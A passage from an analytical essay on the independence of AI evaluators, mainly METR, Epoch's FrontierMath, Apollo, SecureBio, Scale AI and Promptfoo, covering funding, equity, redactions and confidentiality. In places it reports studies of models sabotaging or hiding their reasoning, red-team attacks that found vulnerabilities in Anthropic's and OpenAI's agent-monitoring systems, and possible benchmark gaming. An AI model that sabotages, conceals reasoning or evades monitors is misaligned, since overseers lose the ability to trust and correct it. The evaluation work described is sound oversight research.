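Karnofsky's interest was disclosed but not divested. It came through his wife, Daniela Amodei, so he could not have ended it by selling shares of his own. Even if she had sold all her shares, her job would still have tied the couple's income and reputation to Anthropic. METR's effective remedies were to keep him away from work on Anthropic and OpenAI or to do without his advice.

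Gyges argues that METR was never meaningfully independent, partly because of its ties to Karnofsky and to the foundation that funded METR's parent organisation. Karnofsky had been the foundation's chief executive, METR thanked him in some of its early work, and by September 2026 he was working at Anthropic. Several prominent METR employees had also held senior roles at the foundation.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence about Karnofsky. An unpaid adviser may have no control over what METR publishes, and advice on fundraising would matter much less than advice on how to judge Anthropic's safety claims. Yet METR's old donation policy would have excluded a gift from his wife, because she was a senior decision-maker at a lab. A modest gift from her would probably have influenced METR less than regular advice from her husband, so it makes little sense to ban the gift and rely on disclosure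 alone for the advice.

Where METR discloses a conflict also matters, because someone reading a METR review of Anthropic may never look up METR's advisers. METR's current commitment to disclose unmitigated conflicts in the reports themselves is better, provided it covers advisers who influenced the work as well as the listed contributors. The old disclosure also became incomplete when Karnofsky joined Anthropic, because he then had an interest in the company through his own job as well as his wife's.

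### What it costs to refuse lab money

METR needs researchers who understand how labs train models and design safeguards, because the labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on these details. Many of these researchers could work at a lab instead. METR said in its fundraising post that growing its team was the main constraint on publishing more and better research, and that a shortage of donations partly limited its hiring, especially as lab pay was rising rapidly.

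METR has responded by paying well. It offers base salaries competitive with those at top labs, according to its *Careers* page, and matches retirement contributions up to 8% of salary. Ottenheimer reports that METR advertised one cyberforensics job at $402,048 to $578,583 a year. This is a lot for a nonprofit, and Ottenheimer mocks it, but high pay helps keep evaluators independent because those who already earn a good salary have less reason to please a lab in the hope of being hired.

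However, METR can't match the labs' equity. The average Anthropic employee reportedly holds $44 million in equity, which someone earning $578,583 a year would need about 76 years to make before tax. New recruits to Anthropic will surely get much less than its early staff did, but they can still hope for a large gain.

Refusing employee donations makes it harder to pay even the base salaries. If Transluce had adopted METR's ban in 2025, it would have lost 38% of its revenue and needed to raise 61% more from its other sources to replace it. METR has still grown under its own restrictions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, credits generous donors and strong interest from candidates for a round of hiring that included researchers from leading PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer.

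METR still has only about 35 employees, according to Gyges, who argues that this is far too few to check a company with thousands. More money would help, but METR has decided to refuse it from the people who may be the largest new source. Paying for its own tokens would stretch its budget further. The credits OpenAI reportedly donated for one investigation were worth about a year's salary at the bottom of the range in METR's cyberforensics job advert.

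## How METR's need for access affects what it says in public

A lab's permission is harder for METR to replace than a donor's money, because only that lab can show METR the lab's own unreleased models and internal data. METR can get money from other donors, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to *Updates*, its list of publications.

In the comment disclosing that she had sold all her OpenAI equity, Barnes wrote that many researchers and lab employees, herself included, had felt unable to share honest criticism of labs with more than a few people they trusted. She named three main causes, none of which depends on owning equity: confidentiality agreements, labs' informal power over the people who deal with them, and a general wish to be neutral experts instead of campaigners.

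### Why selling equity leaves these pressures in place

A confidentiality agreement covers whatever a person learns inside a lab, so it forbids criticism that outsiders could not work out. Barnes pointed out that a non-disparagement agreement matters only for criticism based on public information, since the confidentiality agreement already forbids the rest. An evaluator who sells her shares must still keep every confidentiality agreement she has signed.

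METR also restricts what its staff may say. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest end only the researchers testing an unreleased model may know which lab made it. They discuss it under a codename such as "playful-panda". Staff may comment on a lab only if public information alone supports the comment, for example that the lab's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no lab has anything that comes close to doing a certain task.

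These rules keep METR's staff from offering reassurance as well as criticism. Suppose a journalist asks a METR researcher whether any lab has a model capable of some dangerous task, and she knows that none does. If she says so, but refuses to answer the same question a year later, the journalist can infer that something has changed. She therefore has to refuse both times. METR also warns staff against confirming that it doesn't have access to something, because that gives information away too. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it means a lab can deny METR access and expect METR's staff not to mention it in conversation.

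A lab can put informal pressure on its critics without any contract. Barnes's examples range from a lab becoming a bit less keen to collaborate on research, or stricter with one person about confidentiality, to a lab firing a critic's colleagues or lying to other employees about the critic's conduct. A lab can't fire METR's staff, but it can answer their emails slowly, give them a model late or decline the next project. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, so METR could seldom prove that a lab was punishing it. Barnes thought METR's work was limited more by labs' willingness to share access and information than by its own capacity or expertise, even for light work such as commenting on a draft safety policy. A small loss of goodwill could therefore greatly limit what METR can do.

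Suppose an evaluator expects to do ten more reviews of a lab if the two stay on good terms, and thinks that one harsh sentence would raise the chance of a break from 5% to 15%. On average, she would lose one future review by publishing it. Even if she cares only about the public, she may honestly wonder whether she should. She can believe that softening a finding to protect her access helps everyone else, whereas she would probably know that softening it to protect her shares helped herself.

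The evaluators themselves want to be neutral experts. METR tries to be boring, neutral and straightforward, and to explain instead of persuade. That probably makes its findings more credible, especially to officials who distrust campaigners. It can also lead METR to report a number without the alarming conclusion a campaigner would draw from it.

Wanting to be fair to a lab can have a similar effect. In a 2025 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the host said he would have liked OpenAI to explain more when it rated its o1 model as more dangerous than earlier ones. Barnes saw the case as a sign that evaluation frameworks were inadequate, but she didn't want to penalise a company for being more transparent, and she said that OpenAI's safety team was working very hard. Criticising only the labs that publish does encourage the others to publish nothing. But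 the most open labs may also give evaluators the most access, so this restraint could mean less criticism of the companies METR most needs to please.

Barnes's suggestions mainly concern confidentiality. She wanted clear protection for lab employees who report safety concerns, even if they have to reveal confidential information. She also liked the idea of "underlined statements", which are specific promises by a lab to which its employees could anonymously attach public caveats or contradictions. A promise to pause development at a certain level of ability would be suitable. The idea would work less well for outside evaluators, because a lab could easily guess which of the few visitors had written a caveat.

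### Early work that was not an audit

METR grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. METR later asked people not to say that it had audited either model. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to disclose its findings outside the labs. There was also no formal expectation that the results would affect a lab's decision to release a model.

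METR also lacked the access to do a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks) to find out what the model could do at its best. OpenAI gave METR several early versions but not the one it released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems.

The public therefore could not tell from METR's silence about a model whether the model was safe. Barnes said METR had published its clarification to correct the belief that it officially oversaw all the labs and would warn people about anything really concerning. She worried that METR might otherwise make labs look safer than they were.

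An Anthropic employee later cited the disclaimer as evidence that no outside group could yet audit a lab. Barnes replied that it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic would love more outside oversight but couldn't find anyone able to provide it. She thought labs, including Anthropic, could do substantially more. She conceded that METR couldn't promise thorough evaluations of every top lab at short notice, and that labs understandably found this annoying. If METR lacked the capacity to run an evaluation it had formally agreed to, she expected it to tell the public that the lab was not at fault. So METR's founder was willing to contradict a lab in public while hoping for more access from it.

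By 2025 Barnes also objected to the timing of the usual tests, which labs ran shortly before releasing a model. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she argued that a model can be stolen or misused as soon as it exists, and that a company that has spent heavily on training it will find it hard not to use it internally. She wanted labs to assess the risk before starting a big training run. She also suggested that delaying a release could be harmful, because outsiders might learn of a dangerous model too late to warn against building a stronger one. An evaluator that sees only models about to be released can't tell how far ahead the lab's internal models are.

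METR's right to publish has grown since its first tests.

| Work | METR's control over publication | What the lab could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | No right to disclose findings | Everything |
| Review of one section of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review | Any part |
| Work inside Anthropic, on terms announced in October 2026 | Anthropic cannot veto the findings | Sensitive information in categories set beforehand |
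| Assessment of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | METR controlled its methods and conclusions | Any non-public information |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that, under terms announced in October 2026, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic decides whether information falls into a protected category, so METR can presumably object to a redaction but not overrule it. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while a bank can't send its examiners away.

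Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and several others. Several evaluators should find more problems than one evaluator would. They also make it easier for Anthropic to manage without METR if their relationship breaks down.

For its November assessment, METR also gained the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Without this disclosure, a lab with the power to redact can remove the best evidence for a finding and leave readers thinking that the evaluator had little evidence for it.

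### METR's reviews of Anthropic up to October 2026

In its summer 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts along with other materials. METR then asked for more non-public evidence and received it in writing and in conversation.

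METR had read the redacted text, so it could judge the redactions on the public's behalf. It found them justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. Its main disagreement was with Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the claim was imprecise about which tasks it covered, and that the model could in theory do a lot of harmful reasoning by "instinct" without Anthropic's tests making this obvious. This slightly reduced METR's confidence in the report, but it agreed that the risk was low.

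METR and Anthropic both revised their documents several times. That is a good way to correct mistakes, but someone who reads only the final versions can't tell a criticism that Anthropic answered from one that METR dropped. METR acknowledged that its practices would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

In March 2026 METR made such changes easier to follow by publishing two versions of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, each with an appendix on how they differ. One covers Anthropic's report as of 11 February, and the other covers a version Anthropic shared on 3 March. METR had again seen an unredacted report and other materials, and thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Two weeks later it announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking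 Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities.

METR was much more critical in May. Anthropic's February risk report had argued, based partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6, that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The survey had a small sample, coarse questions and problems with its framing, and METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

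Anthropic had also wrongly counted a missing answer as a negative one, which can matter in a small survey. Suppose ten people are asked whether a model could replace a researcher, and nine say no while the tenth leaves the question blank. The tenth may have been the only one to notice something alarming, but a reader told that all ten said no wouldn't know an answer was missing.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed that the risk was very low because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating an important field.

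METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, so it wrote an updated review to match the changes. But it recommended the original review to readers, because there it had assessed the report as first received. This was the right choice, because if an evaluator published only the updated review, a lab could put out a weak argument, fix it with the evaluator's help and end up with a favorable review.

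Much of Anthropic's evidence was non-public, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR stated that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this information out, a check it had made in October 2025. METR had seen some of the evidence through other work with Anthropic. An evaluator that loses a lab's trust would therefore lose both its next project and information that could help it criticise the lab in other work.

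Jurkovic and colleagues published a smaller review in October 2026, which they called relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report. After Anthropic commented on a draft, they made minor changes, mostly to wording and clarity, but did not change any conclusions. Anthropic did not use its veto, but this is weak evidence that the reviewers were free to write what they wanted, because they had agreed to the veto and may have written with it in mind.

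### The November 2026 assessment

METR published a much larger investigation on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free tokens for the work, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

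*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling its access "unprecedented". The access covered training metrics, computing power, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. But METR did learn when models had become available to most of Anthropic's employees. This partly addressed Barnes's 2025 complaint, because METR could now follow progress inside the lab as well as through public releases.

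Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them. The main evidence they could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On this index, progress had been about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

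Readers can check only part of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. It admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", a phrase that Brinsa quotes.

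The redactions weaken some conclusions more than others. Readers can still examine the benchmark trend and METR's different ways of fitting it. But benchmark scores can't show whether AI caused the acceleration or whether Anthropic had, for example, hired more good researchers. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are missing. Mowshowitz says the analysis of what might slow progress down is missing too. Without this material, the public has to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

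METR also criticised Anthropic's August risk report, after reading both the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, which is 1.5% below two, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

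The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatically faster progress. As Cotra explains it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have thought Anthropic was safely below a factor of two, while the private version left the question open.

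Anthropic could have redacted this comparison, since the private wording was non-public information, but METR was able to publish it. That supports Anthropic's claim that its redactions were meant to protect commercial secrets rather than its reputation. Only people who have read the redacted passages can tell whether that is true of every redaction.

Anthropic largely accepted METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of them matched his own views and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In the same week, Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's assessment may have contributed to this change, but Anthropic had its own data and was already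 close to the same conclusion.

Cotra, who works at METR, went further than METR had. Writing in a personal capacity the day after the assessment appeared, she argued that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already and that the acceleration could compound very quickly. She had not worked on the project or seen the unredacted report, so METR's confidentiality rules left her freer to comment than colleagues who had seen the evidence.

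The redactions soon became a political issue in Britain. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) told Byrne that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but considered the missing information too commercially sensitive to share. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

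Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the evidence, but doesn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. This argument is strong because Anthropic had already shown METR the evidence on similar terms. Anthropic could reply that politicians are more likely to leak it than a small team that practises keeping secrets. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report. METR can't resolve the matter itself, because Anthropic decides who else may see the evidence.

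### Whether dependence has softened METR's criticism

METR's criticism of Anthropic became sharper as METR had more to lose, whereas fear of losing access should have made it milder. In October 2025 METR found the evidence clear and reasonably complete, but by May 2026 it was calling the evidence inadequate. Three months later, Anthropic let METR begin its most extensive investigation yet, and METR criticised the company again at the end of it. This is good evidence that an evaluator can criticise a lab whose permission it needs.

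METR's public criticism of Anthropic is weaker evidence against the claim that dependence softens criticism a little. In October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR faulted parts of Anthropic's case but agreed that the risk was low. The risk may well have been low, so METR's agreement doesn't show bias. But a lab can respond to this sort of criticism by improving its survey or its wording, without changing its plans. A harder test would be a case where METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use and the lab disagreed, which didn't happen in any of these reviews.

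METR's November criticism that Anthropic had understated its acceleration also had a possible commercial upside for the company. Investors may be pleased to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before, especially two weeks before its shares go on sale. METR's criticism in May had no such upside for Anthropic, so it is more convincing evidence of METR's independence.

An evaluator could soften a report without outsiders noticing, by choosing a milder word, putting the reassuring sentence first, or raising a criticism in a meeting and leaving it out of the report. METR wrote in November that it was "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. The evidence may have supported exactly that word, or METR may have chosen it partly out of tact, and an outsider can't tell which. METR could make this easier to check by giving each draft to a trusted third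 party before the lab sees it. The third party could then compare the draft with the published version if someone accused METR of weakening its findings.

Anthropic's tolerance is also poor evidence of how other labs would behave. All five reviews of risk reports listed in METR's *Updates* concern Anthropic, which chose to work with METR. A company that reacted badly to criticism would probably never have invited a review. METR has also published unwelcome findings about OpenAI, but OpenAI had cooperated too. In October 2026, a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

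When METR publishes nothing about a lab, the lab may have refused access, METR may never have asked, or the work may still be secret. METR could remove much of this ambiguity by regularly publishing a table of what each major lab had allowed it to see and whether METR could publish the results. It would need to get the labs to agree to this in advance, and could list any that refused as "no agreement".

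## Evaluators that labs pay or partly own

METR refuses lab money, but several other evaluators charge labs for their work. Labs have also bought stakes in a few companies that test or study models. A lab that pays for a test may also acquire rights over it. OpenAI acquired such rights in 2024, when it commissioned Epoch AI to write FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems.

### OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath

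A mathematics benchmark works only if models have not seen the answers, because a model that saw a solution in training can repeat it without reasoning. Epoch therefore left nearly all of FrontierMath's problems unpublished. It had the contributing mathematicians sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 LessWrong post by an Epoch contractor. The contractor believed that most people, including most contributors, thought no lab could see the questions.

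OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and reported that it had solved just over 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%, according to Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. On the day of the announcement, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. This was the first public sign of OpenAI's involvement, but Epoch did not say there that OpenAI could see the problems.

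Epoch described the contract only after the contractor complained. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives these terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them.
- OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a held-out set of 50.
- Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
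- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor.

Before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the conflict of interest. It received permission shortly before the o3 announcement, so OpenAI decided when the public would learn of the conflict. Epoch could have postponed the benchmark's announcement until OpenAI agreed, but it went ahead. For about six weeks, people discussed FrontierMath as a private test that no lab had backed.

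Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments under the contractor's post. He wrote that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from revealing who paid and what OpenAI could see. Epoch AI later said the agreement never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both statements can be true if the contract only barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's name and the details of its access. Epoch had told some mathematicians, but not others, that an unnamed lab was paying. OpenAI shares the blame for the public secrecy, but Epoch could have told every contributor that much.

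Some commenters thought contributors would have refused the work if they had known. One didn't mind the money, or even OpenAI's access to the solutions, but objected to the concealment. That seems the right complaint, because a mathematician who thinks faster AI progress is dangerous might gladly help measure it but not want to give a lab a tool for speeding it up.

### Whether OpenAI's access distorted the scores

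Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. One commenter told him to get that in writing. A contributor replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, because outsiders could hardly check it and developers often don't notice what data they are training on.

Other commenters thought a ban on training didn't address the main risk, which was that a lab could use the benchmark to guide its research. For example, a lab could build twenty small experimental models, test each one on the benchmark, and keep the methods that score best. The final score would then probably overstate the finished model's ability, even though none of the models had trained on the problems. Other labs couldn't do the same because they had no copy of the benchmark. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3.

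The held-out problems were meant to settle such doubts, and Besiroglu's apology suggested that they were ready. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing them and had not yet verified the 25% score, though he believed it was legitimate. The economist Romer quoted Glazer's message in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* and wrote of the benchmark's "collapse".

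FrontierMath survived, partly because Epoch now discloses exactly what OpenAI can see. For GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model, Epoch compares performance on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with performance on problems whose solutions only Epoch has. FrontierMath's hardest problems are in Tier 4.

| Problems | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where only Epoch has them |
|---|---|---|
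| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions it owned, the model should have done better on those problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that it did better on them in Tiers 1–3 but much worse in Tier 4, and that neither difference is statistically significant. These results suggest there was no gross cheating, but they are less informative about small advantages. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the gap would have to reach roughly 15 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The results also can't show how OpenAI obtained its score for o3 in 2024.

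### Epoch's rules since the apology

Epoch AI first promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, later conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in the results for OpenAI's models. He also said Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks, give labs equitable access to them, and name the funders on release.

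Ownership is the most important of these changes because an evaluator that owns its questions can refuse to hand them over. Disclosure informed readers of OpenAI's advantage but did not remove it. The ownership rule did not cover existing contracts, however. Epoch had agreed to write Tier 4 for OpenAI before adopting the rule, so OpenAI still got exclusive access to 28 of that tier's 48 private problems.

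Epoch AI followed the new approach in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of problems that no mathematician has solved. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation, supported the project. Because the problems are unsolved, there are no solutions for a sponsor to see. Epoch has programs that check whether a proposed answer is right, and it offers them to everyone for a fee on the same terms. OpenAI is listed as a 2026 client for one of these programs.

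Epoch has also shown that a paying customer can get a bad result. xAI, which makes the Grok models, paid for an evaluation of Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Grok 4 solved 2% of the Tier 4 problems. Network errors and timeouts affected eight of the 48 attempts, and Epoch generally marked those attempts incorrect under its rules for such failures. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement with xAI and publishes all results regardless of performance. However, an evaluator has much less room to favor a customer when marking mathematics answers, which are either right or wrong, than when judging whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

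When Epoch tested a Google system that helps mathematicians with research, Epoch's staff typed in the problems and collected the answers, so the developers never saw the questions. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems, a record at the time. The score isn't directly comparable with most others, because Epoch normally runs models in its own software with a strict limit on how much text they can process.

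None of these rules covers Epoch's investments. Epoch puts some of its funds in a diversified portfolio that includes semiconductor and AI stocks, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. It reasons that gains on these stocks would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This hedge would be sensible if Epoch only studied the industry, but it also tests models, and a good score might raise the price of shares it owns. Recusing individual staff can't help, because the whole organisation benefits. Epoch could keep most of the hedge and avoid most of the conflict by not investing in companies whose models it tests.

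Staff may also be planning businesses of their own. By June 2025, Besiroglu and three colleagues had left Epoch to found Mechanize, a start-up that creates data for training AI to automate work. Labs are obvious potential customers. Epoch regards such departures as natural, and an evaluator can hardly forbid them, but it could ask staff who are planning a business not to work on evaluations of likely customers.

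### What Apollo and SecureBio promise

Under its November 2025 policy, Apollo Research generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. Apart from these fees, it takes no grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome and any work that would misrepresent its research.

The market price and the ban on other money support each other. Apollo would be subsidising a rich company if it worked at a steep discount, and if a lab paid five times the going rate, the excess would be a gift that gave Apollo a strong reason to want the next contract. But a market price is hard to establish when only a handful of organisations offer the service and a handful of labs buy it. Apollo could help by publishing its fees, or at least the share of its income that comes from each lab, but Apollo's policy does not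 include a commitment to do so.

Apollo excludes any individual "considered to have a financial interest" in an organisation from evaluations of that organisation. It does not say that staff must sell lab shares or are barred from holding them. Under the published wording, an employee with OpenAI stock could not evaluate OpenAI but could evaluate Anthropic. A stake in a rival is also a conflict, as with Jacob Coxon's OpenAI shares, so the rule should cover competitors. Recusal also works only if the person stays out of informal conversations about the evaluation, which is difficult in a small office.

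SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, takes a position between METR's and Apollo's. Under principles it published in 2026, it asks companies to cover its costs in some engagements and accepts no money in others. It states which in every public report. Like Apollo, it refuses money that depends on results. It also gives developers no organisational or financial control over its research. It discloses other potential conflicts relevant to an assessment, but the principles set no rule on staff equity and refer readers to a separate policy.

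SecureBio's most useful practice is publishing its own report or statement alongside the lab's, where disclosure is appropriate, so that its findings aren't "taken out of context". It did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Labs usually describe outside tests in a system card, a document released with a new model, and choose which results to mention and how to word them. A lab could accurately report that a model failed to design a pathogen but leave out that it gave expert-level help with several of the steps.

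Developers see the report first and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove a result just because it is unfavourable. SecureBio tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Some of its results are too dangerous to publish, since a detailed account of what a model got right could help an attacker. SecureBio, not the lab, decides what to withhold, and readers have to trust its judgement.

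Apollo's policy has no equivalent promise of a separate report. The policy starts every project at the highest level of secrecy and requires a justification for sharing more. This is a reasonable precaution for research on deceptive models, but it means a paying lab's own account may be the only one the public reads.

SecureBio also avoids the mistake that damaged FrontierMath, which Epoch protected in 2024 with little more than a verbal promise. SecureBio's contracts forbid companies to train on any of its material. It keeps some tasks entirely to itself and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. For its other private tests, it withholds the solutions and reports only overall scores, so a developer can't find out which tasks a model failed and train it to pass them. These measures give SecureBio some protection even if a company breaks its contract.

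### Labs that own part of an evaluator

If a lab owns part of an evaluator, the evaluator's employees can't sell that stake as they could sell their own shares in the lab. The lab gains when the evaluator's value rises, though the evaluator doesn't automatically gain when the lab's does. The lab may also have a say in who runs the evaluator, what it works on and whether it gets more money.

Meta's investment in Scale AI is the largest example. Scale mainly labels data for training models, but its research arm also builds benchmarks and tests models. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, as FedScoop reported. Companies could test their models with Scale and choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale said that under the arrangement the government would create benchmarks and "independent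 entities" would do the testing.

Four months later, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that the shares carry no votes and that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, was moving to Meta to work on superintelligence. He kept a seat on Scale's board. Scale said he would take no part in running the company and that its conflict-of-interest rules included recusal and a duty to protect confidential information. His interim successor, Jason Droege, said Meta had no "preferential access", according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025).

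These safeguards mainly protect secrets, which were the biggest worry for Scale's other customers. They do less for the credibility of its tests. Scale has continued to publish rankings of AI models since the deal, including a new one based on users' votes (Bloomberg, *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). It says that leading labs cite its benchmarks "across major model releases and system cards" (Liu, *Introducing Scale Labs*, 2026). If one of Meta's models does well in such a ranking, readers have good reason to ask who owns the company that compiled it, even if Scale's staff were fair. Scale could reduce the suspicion by stating Meta's stake beside every ranking, as Epoch states OpenAI's funding beside its FrontierMath scores.

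Anthropic's interest in Goodfire is much smaller and raises a milder concern. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Anthropic joined its $50 million funding round in April 2025, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In that announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls interpretability one of the best bets for making models understandable. This was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Goodfire had earlier received an investment from a fund that the investment firm Menlo Ventures runs with Anthropic, according to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*.

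Goodfire sells tools and does research, so it isn't an evaluator in the way that METR is. A conflict would arise if it vouched for the safety of an Anthropic model or criticised a rival's. Its tools might well become part of such assessments, since looking inside a model is one way to check it for deception. Goodfire later raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* does not name Anthropic among the investors in that round, though its list ends with "and others". Anthropic's share of Goodfire has probably shrunk, but neither company's announcement gives its size.

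OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying all of Promptfoo, which makes software that businesses use to attack their own AI applications and find weaknesses before criminals do. OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents that do office work. More than a quarter of the Fortune 500 already used Promptfoo's tools.

A business might use Promptfoo's tools to decide whether to buy from OpenAI or a competitor, and under the deal, OpenAI would employ the people who write the tests. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep the software open source and continue supporting other companies' models. Open code is a strong safeguard. If a new version tested OpenAI's models less strictly, outsiders could read the changes, run the old version for comparison, or develop their own copy. However, they couldn't make OpenAI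 invest in tests that would embarrass it, and they couldn't tell from the code which tests had been left unwritten.

### Should labs pay for their own evaluations?

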